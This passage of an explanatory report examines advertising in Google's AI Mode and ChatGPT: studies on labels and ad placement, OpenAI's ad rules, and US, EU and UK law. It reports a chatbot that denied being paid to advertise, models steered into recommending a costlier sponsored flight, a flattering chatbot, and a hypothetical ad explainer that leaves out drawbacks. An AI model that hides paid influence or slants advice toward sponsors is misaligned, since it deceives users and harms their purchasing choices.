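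People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled ads than when they had no ads, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Labelling the ads lowered those ratings, but they stayed above the ratings for answers without ads. Several people were angry when they realised the answers had contained ads.

Only four participants clicked the label for more information, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the ads. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. People may well ask AI Mode about its ads too, so they need a truthful reply to "is this an ad?" as well as a visible label.

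Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that included an ad whenever one was even remotely relevant, often by working a brand name into a sentence. AI Mode's ads have pictures, prices and their own cards, which should make them easier to spot. But the sponsored coffee maker Kaziukenas found in May was listed among unpaid cards that looked almost the same.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) tested ads in the setting closest to Google's own products. The experiment compared four ad positions, with and without a disclosure, on 303 people, or about 38 per combination. People were less likely to recognise ads inside an AI Overview, even with the disclosure, and those who recognised them less had a stronger intention to buy. This second result is a correlation, so missing the ad may have made people keener on the product, or people who already liked the product may have been slower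 to see it as advertising. The experiment also used a single summary, whereas a person using AI Mode may see several ads over a long conversation.

People do not reliably remember whether they saw a label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of conversations about public policy, found that 150 of the 509 people who had seen no label said they remembered one. If 60 out of 100 people say they saw a label on an ad, but 30% of those who missed it would say so anyway, then only about 43 saw it and the other 17 were mistaken. A company that surveyed only people who had been shown a labelled ad would overestimate how well the label worked.

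In ordinary search, Google has made its ad labels more prominent. Since October 2025, it has grouped text ads under a single, larger "Sponsored results" heading that stays on the screen as people scroll. Google says that in its tests the design helped people navigate the top of the page, but it did not say whether they became better at recognising ads.

### Where readers prefer the ad

The position of the ad also matters, and the best position depends on the label. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same short ad in four positions in each answer, using 258 conversations. Readers compared two versions at a time and could call a tie. The paper converts the results into scores that add up to 1 in each column, so a position with no advantage would get 0.25.

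| Position of the ad | Score without a label | Score with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | **0.352** | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | **0.364** |

Under the researchers' model, about 59% (0.364 ÷ 0.616) of readers with a preference would choose a labelled ad placed after the answer over one placed late in it. Without the label, 56% would choose the ad late in the answer. Readers apparently prefer an ad that blends in only when they don't know it is an ad.

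Readers also said they were most likely to click on the ad after the answer, with or without a label. If that is true of AI Mode, Google's original ad position below the answer suited both readers and advertisers, and its newer positions in the middle are worse for both. But these were text ads of about 25 words, and readers only reported what they would click. A row of product photographs might produce different results, and Google can measure real clicks.

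Google would need people for such a test, because AI models were poor substitutes. Ai and colleagues asked eight models to judge the same pairs, then swapped the order of the two versions in each pair. On average, the models gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time.

### Does payment change the recommendations?

The best public evidence from AI Mode suggests that buying an ad doesn't put a company into the answer. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* (2026) reports that SE Ranking, a search software company, examined 50,032 commercial searches in the United States on 30 June 2026. Only 11.53% of advertisers' websites were among the sources cited for the searches on which they advertised. SE Ranking also compared advertisers with similar websites that did not advertise, and found no advantage for the advertisers.

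SE Ranking's study excluded product carousels and counted citations rather than recommendations. Its figures would therefore misrepresent an answer that cited a review site but recommended an advertiser's vacuum cleaner, or one that cited the manufacturer only for the machine's weight. Google could settle whether advertising affects the answers by publishing a comparison of responses to the same questions with its advertising system on and off.

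Experiments like the one Owens described to the Senate subcommittee suggest that a company could make its model favour advertisers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their operator gently nudged them to. The paper itself tested 12 models and found that users could defend themselves with a short request, such as asking for a table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI.

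The researchers wrote the models' instructions in these experiments, but Google writes them in AI Mode, so the independence of the answers depends on Google's choices, which outsiders can check only indirectly.

### Less trust, same choice

A label can make people trust a chatbot less without making them resist its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. The same could happen in shopping, where someone who tells Ipsos that ads make AI search less trustworthy might still buy the first coffee maker on the list.

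Stating the chatbot's intent plainly might work better than a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people were less persuaded about policy when they had learned beforehand that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But when Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, more than half still chose one of those books. The results may differ because people defend their political opinions more firmly than their taste in books.

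### One company on both sides of the explainer

The "independent AI explainer" in Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads comes from the same company that sells the space.

Google argues that buyers want to know how a product suits their situation, which they can't learn from an advertiser's standard text. Gemini can pick out the details that matter for a particular question. Advertisers also have more reason to exaggerate than Google does, because Google needs people to come back for their next search. Taylor told Seufert that better models had reduced irrelevant ads by 40%, which presumably helped both users and advertisers.

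Google's interests don't always match the buyer's, however. Suppose reviewers complain that an espresso machine is noisy, and its maker will pay $20 in advertising for each sale. An explainer that mentions the noise brings 40 clicks and two sales, worth $40 to Google. An explainer that leaves it out brings 60 clicks:

- If the extra visitors discover the noise on the shop's website and leave, there are still two sales. The maker lowers its bid, and Google still earns about $40.
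- If one of them buys the machine without finding out, there are three sales and Google can earn $60. The buyer gets a noisy machine.

Google has little reason to attract clicks that don't lead to a sale, but it can profit from leaving out information when doing so leads to one. Returns and bad reviews would eventually reduce the gain, though many people put up with a disappointing purchase.

The explainer also makes the "Sponsored" label harder to interpret. The label means that somebody paid for the ad, while the word "independent" suggests that part of it is impartial. The reader has also just seen unpaid advice from Gemini, and the explainer is more text from the same company's model. PPC Land reports that Srinivasan said at the May event that "the best ads must be answers", but the more an ad resembles an answer, the harder it may be to recognize as an ad.

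Outsiders could test the explainer's independence by asking AI Mode about a product when no ad for it appears, then comparing that answer with the explainer. If the ordinary answer regularly mentioned drawbacks such as noise, poor battery life or a short warranty and the explainer did not, it would be inaccurate to call the explainer "independent". Salvi and colleagues go further and suggest separating the recommending system from commercial goals and letting independent auditors inspect its instructions.

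### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, two days before Google announced its retailer format. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence answers and are always clearly labelled and "visually separated from the organic answer". According to PPC Land, Google also says that advertising doesn't change the substance of its answers. But Google has not made a similar promise to separate ads from answers, and Highlighted Answers appear in the answer's own list.

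Under OpenAI's rules, the company chooses from ads that advertisers submit, and the rules include nothing like Google's explainer. It bases the choice on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not the chats. Users can dismiss an ad, see why they got it, delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. They can also avoid ads by paying for a higher subscription or accepting fewer free messages.

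Like Google, OpenAI keeps ads away from some sensitive subjects. During its test, these included health, mental health and politics. It also showed no ads to users who said they were under 18 or seemed to be.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It did not define the metrics or give numbers. The low dismissal rate could mean that people found the ads useful, ignored them or didn't notice them. By August OpenAI had extended the ads to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

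Kaziukenas expects OpenAI to follow Google and move its ads from the bottom of the response into the text. To do that, OpenAI would have to give up its promise to keep ads visually separate, which is the part of its rules that an ordinary user can check.

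## Competition law and consumer protection

Laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom already apply to parts of AI Mode, but no regulator or court appears to have ruled on its ads or checkout. The EU fined Google in July 2026 for favouring its own services in Search, but the decision did not cover AI Mode. A British rule on ranking explicitly includes AI Mode, but it does not take effect until 17 December and does not apply to ads.

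| Matter | What it could reach in AI Mode | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US search monopoly case | Distribution contracts and data, not the layout of answers | Both sides appealing |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Ads that people mistake for answers | General law, in force |
| EU ban on favouring one's own services | Possibly product listings, ads and checkout | Google fined over Search; no timetable for AI Mode as of September |
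| EU antitrust case on publishers' content | The use of their articles in answers | Opened in December 2025 |
| UK fair ranking rule | Unpaid results | Starts on 17 December |
| UK publisher rule | The use of their articles in answers | Imposed in June; some controls due by about March 2027 |

### The American monopoly case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. The case was mainly about contracts in which Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, which made it hard for rivals to reach users.

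By the time Mehta chose the remedies, in September 2025, AI chatbots had become possible competitors to Google. He barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He also required it to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors, potentially including AI companies. But Google could keep Chrome and continue paying for default positions. Because AI Mode is part of Search, a phone maker that accepts payment to make Search the default also steers its customers towards AI Mode.

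Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, but refused to make it give advertisers data on individual queries or restore a strict exact match option. Either would have helped advertisers know what they are buying in AI Mode. The remedies don't control where Google puts ads in an answer or which products it recommends.

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that "competition on the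 merits never violates the antitrust laws", MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

Google lost a second American case, over the software that places ads on other companies' websites. In an order released in September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up that business. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges, after finding that Google had broken the law, left it able to keep competing unfairly. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. A breakup would have had little direct effect on AI Mode, where Google sells ads on its own pages.

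### When an ad counts as deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under its 2015 policy statement, an ad can be deceptive because its format misleads people about whether it is an ad, even if its claims about the product are true. In a nonbinding guidance letter from 2013, FTC staff asked search engines to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones with clear labels and visual cues, whatever form search might take in future. Both documents are older than AI Mode, so they don't explain how to label an ad in the middle of a conversation.

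To win a case, the FTC would have to show that Google's presentation was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices. Misleading a significant minority can be enough. A "Sponsored" tag therefore helps Google only if people notice and understand it. Google could defend the separate block below an answer fairly easily, but it would have more difficulty defending the placement of the sponsored coffee maker that Kaziukenas found among unpaid recommendations.

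When Google expanded ads in AI Mode in October, it said that "click-through rates are already similar between sponsored and organic product list items", as Schwartz reported. Similar rates could mean that the ads are as useful as the unpaid listings, or that people can't tell the two apart.

### The EU's decision on Google Search

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. This rule has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024.

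On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million, of which €460 million was for breaking this rule and the rest was for restrictions in the Google Play app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The favoured services included comparison shopping, flights, hotels, translation and sports results (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026).

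PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) describes the reasoning in the full text, which runs to 153 pages. The Commission had to establish three things:

- Google offers a service that is separate from its search engine and shows it in or beside the results.
- Other companies offer similar services, which Google also ranks.
- Google gives its own service better treatment, such as more frequent display, bigger pictures or more for users to click on.

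A block of shopping results counts as a separate service when people can filter and compare competing offers on Google's page with a view to buying. It can also be one if Google fills it from a preselected pool of suppliers rather than from a general search of websites. The Commission applied this test to Google's paid product ads as well as its free listings. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

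The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Google had 60 days to comply, a period that would have ended on 21 September if the Commission notified it on the day of the decision. If Google continues to break the rule after that, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, about €49 million a day, but only through a further decision. At the maximum rate, the penalties would exceed the original fine within ten days.

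In July, the Commission said that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that talks would continue. It published neither the proposals nor a timetable. It also credited Google with "substantial progress" on free services such as hotels and flights, but rail, airline and hospitality groups wrote the same day in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that "how compliance will work in practice" remained unresolved.

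The question isn't urgent yet for ads in AI Mode, because Google's October 2026 expansion included no EU countries. Google gave no reason for excluding the EU.

A separate DMA decision of 16 July may help AI Mode's competitors. It requires Google to share anonymised search data with eligible search engines, including AI chatbots that can search, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

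### Britain's rule for unpaid results

On 10 October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. A company with this status has substantial and entrenched market power but hasn't necessarily broken the law. The status allows the CMA to impose rules tailored to the company.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, contains the most specific ranking rule for AI Mode in any of the three jurisdictions. Google must use objective criteria to rank and present unpaid results in AI Mode. It may not consider whether a business advertises with Google or has another commercial arrangement with it. It must also apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent ones from other companies, although it can depart from this last duty for up to six months while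 testing a new feature.

Businesses get at least 30 business days' warning of ranking changes they can respond to, and at least 15 business days' warning of other significant changes that Google can explain. If 50 publishers complain within 30 business days about the effects of a change, Google has to pass their complaints to the CMA. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, so it includes shops.

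During the CMA's consultation, several respondents asked it to extend the fair ranking rule to paid results, and a few argued that ads and unpaid results were becoming harder to separate. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA said it had found no new evidence or argument that justified a wider rule. It may still introduce measures on the transparency of search advertising and the treatment of specialised search services. If Google brings ads in AI Mode to Britain as planned, shoppers there could see lists in which the rule covers the unpaid results but not the ads.

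The ranking rule also does not cover the Gemini app, because the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* treats the Gemini assistant as separate from general search. The same product with the same "Buy" button could therefore fall under the rule in AI Mode but not in the app.

Another British requirement could create competition for Direct Offers. Since September, Google has had to let users send their search data to other companies, such as cashback and discount services. A discount company could use the data to make its own offer to someone who has been searching for a rug.

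### One answer under three laws

In the golf-shoe session from November, AI Mode cited entries from Google's own Shopping Graph and showed ads below the answer. Suppose the same page also had a "Buy" button that opened Google's checkout, and that a rival price-comparison site complained. It would have to rely on different rules for different parts of the page:

| Part of the page | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
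|---|---|---|---|
| Google's product entries | Show that the design shut out rivals and harmed competition | Show a separate service, similar rivals and better treatment | Show that Google judged its own entries by different criteria |
| Ads | Same, or show that people mistake them for answers | Same three points | Outside the ranking rule |
| Google's checkout | Show that it shut out rivals and harmed competition | Same three points | Show that ranking or presentation depended on a deal with Google |

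The complaint would be strongest in the EU. AI Mode compares prices and reviews, and its product panel lists shops that sell the same item, much as a comparison site does. Google's entries have pictures, prices and perhaps a button, while a rival site might get only a link. If the Commission followed its July reasoning, the rival wouldn't need to show that it had lost any customers.

Alphabet made a serious counterargument in the July case. It said that the DMA defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers, and that a search engine may use data feeds as well as web pages. The Commission accepted that results can take any format but judged each unit by what people could do with it. Google's argument should be stronger for AI Mode's written answer, which draws on a wide search of the web, than for the product panel or checkout. PPC Land notes that a Frankfurt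 court also interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly in a case about AI Overviews, though the court acknowledged that it was unresolved whether such summaries are part of a search engine.

In Britain, the rival would have trouble proving which criteria Google used, because outsiders can't see them. The CMA can demand the evidence, and Google must send the CMA regular compliance reports.

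The "Buy" button may conflict with the British rule, which bars Google from basing the order or presentation of unpaid results on a commercial arrangement. Only shops that Google has accepted for checkout get the button. Google could answer that the button reflects a function the shop has built, much as a picture appears only if the shop has photographs. That seems reasonable, though it would be less convincing if Google turned away shops that had built the same connection.

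An American court would probably be the hardest to persuade. Before the monopoly trial, Mehta threw out the states' claim that the design of Google's results page had illegally harmed specialised search companies, because the states lacked evidence of harm to competition. He later ruled against Google over its distribution contracts. A new plaintiff would need the evidence that the states lacked, and Google could respond that showing prices and a checkout button makes its product better.

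### Would Google's replies answer the complaint?

Google stresses that the seller remains the merchant of record. This is a good answer to the charge that Google is becoming a shop, since a seller such as DICK'S Sporting Goods would still make the sale and handle any refund. It doesn't address objections from comparison sites, which don't sell goods themselves but compete with Google to decide which sellers a shopper sees. Google keeps that role even when another company is the merchant of record.

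The second reply is that UCP is open to rivals, some of which help to run it. That would weaken a claim that Google was tying shops to its own services, but an open standard doesn't give comparison sites space in AI Mode.

Inviting the site to become a partner might not be enough in the EU. In its July decision, the Commission held that Google doesn't treat similar services equally if, without justification, it requires them to become its business partners to get the same prominence. As partners, they would be suppliers to Google's service.

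The DMA also bars a gatekeeper from requiring businesses to use its payment services. Checkout in AI Mode runs on Google Pay, but a shop can send customers to its own website through cart transfer instead. A complainant would have to show that shops had no real choice, perhaps because Google gave much less prominence to those that declined AI Mode checkout.

### Publishers and the readers who stay on Google

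*Artificial intelligence* (Cousins, 2026) reports publishers' complaints that people read Google's summary and never visit the site it came from. Ad revenue then shifts from the site to Google. Suppose a site that reviews vacuum cleaners earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits, and AI answers cut its visits from 10,000 to 7,000. The site loses $60, while Google can still sell an ad below an answer that relied on its reviews.

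On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust case that covers AI Mode. It is investigating whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, according to PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers AI advantages in data and infrastructure access*. The case falls under the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position, so the Commission must show both dominance and abuse, which is more than the Digital Markets Act requires. Opening a case doesn't mean the Commission has found either.

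Google's reply is that its AI features send "billions of clicks" to websites every week, as Pichai put it in July 2026. Publishers' main complaint is that fewer people click, and Pichai didn't say how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI answers. He also didn't say how many of the clicks went to publishers rather than shops. Google handles about 96 billion searches a week (5 trillion a year), so even several billion clicks could be a low rate.

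British publishers should soon be able to check part of this themselves, because a rule the CMA imposed on 3 June 2026 requires Google to give them detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. Google must also let them withhold their content from those features without ranking them lower in ordinary results for doing so. Google told the CMA it would need nine months to offer this control for individual pages, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

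Opting out may not bring many readers back. If one reviewer of vacuum cleaners withdraws, AI Mode can use another's reviews or, as with the golf shoes, product descriptions from Google's own database. Publishers have a better chance of regaining readers if Google can't find their information elsewhere, or if a large group of them withdraws together.
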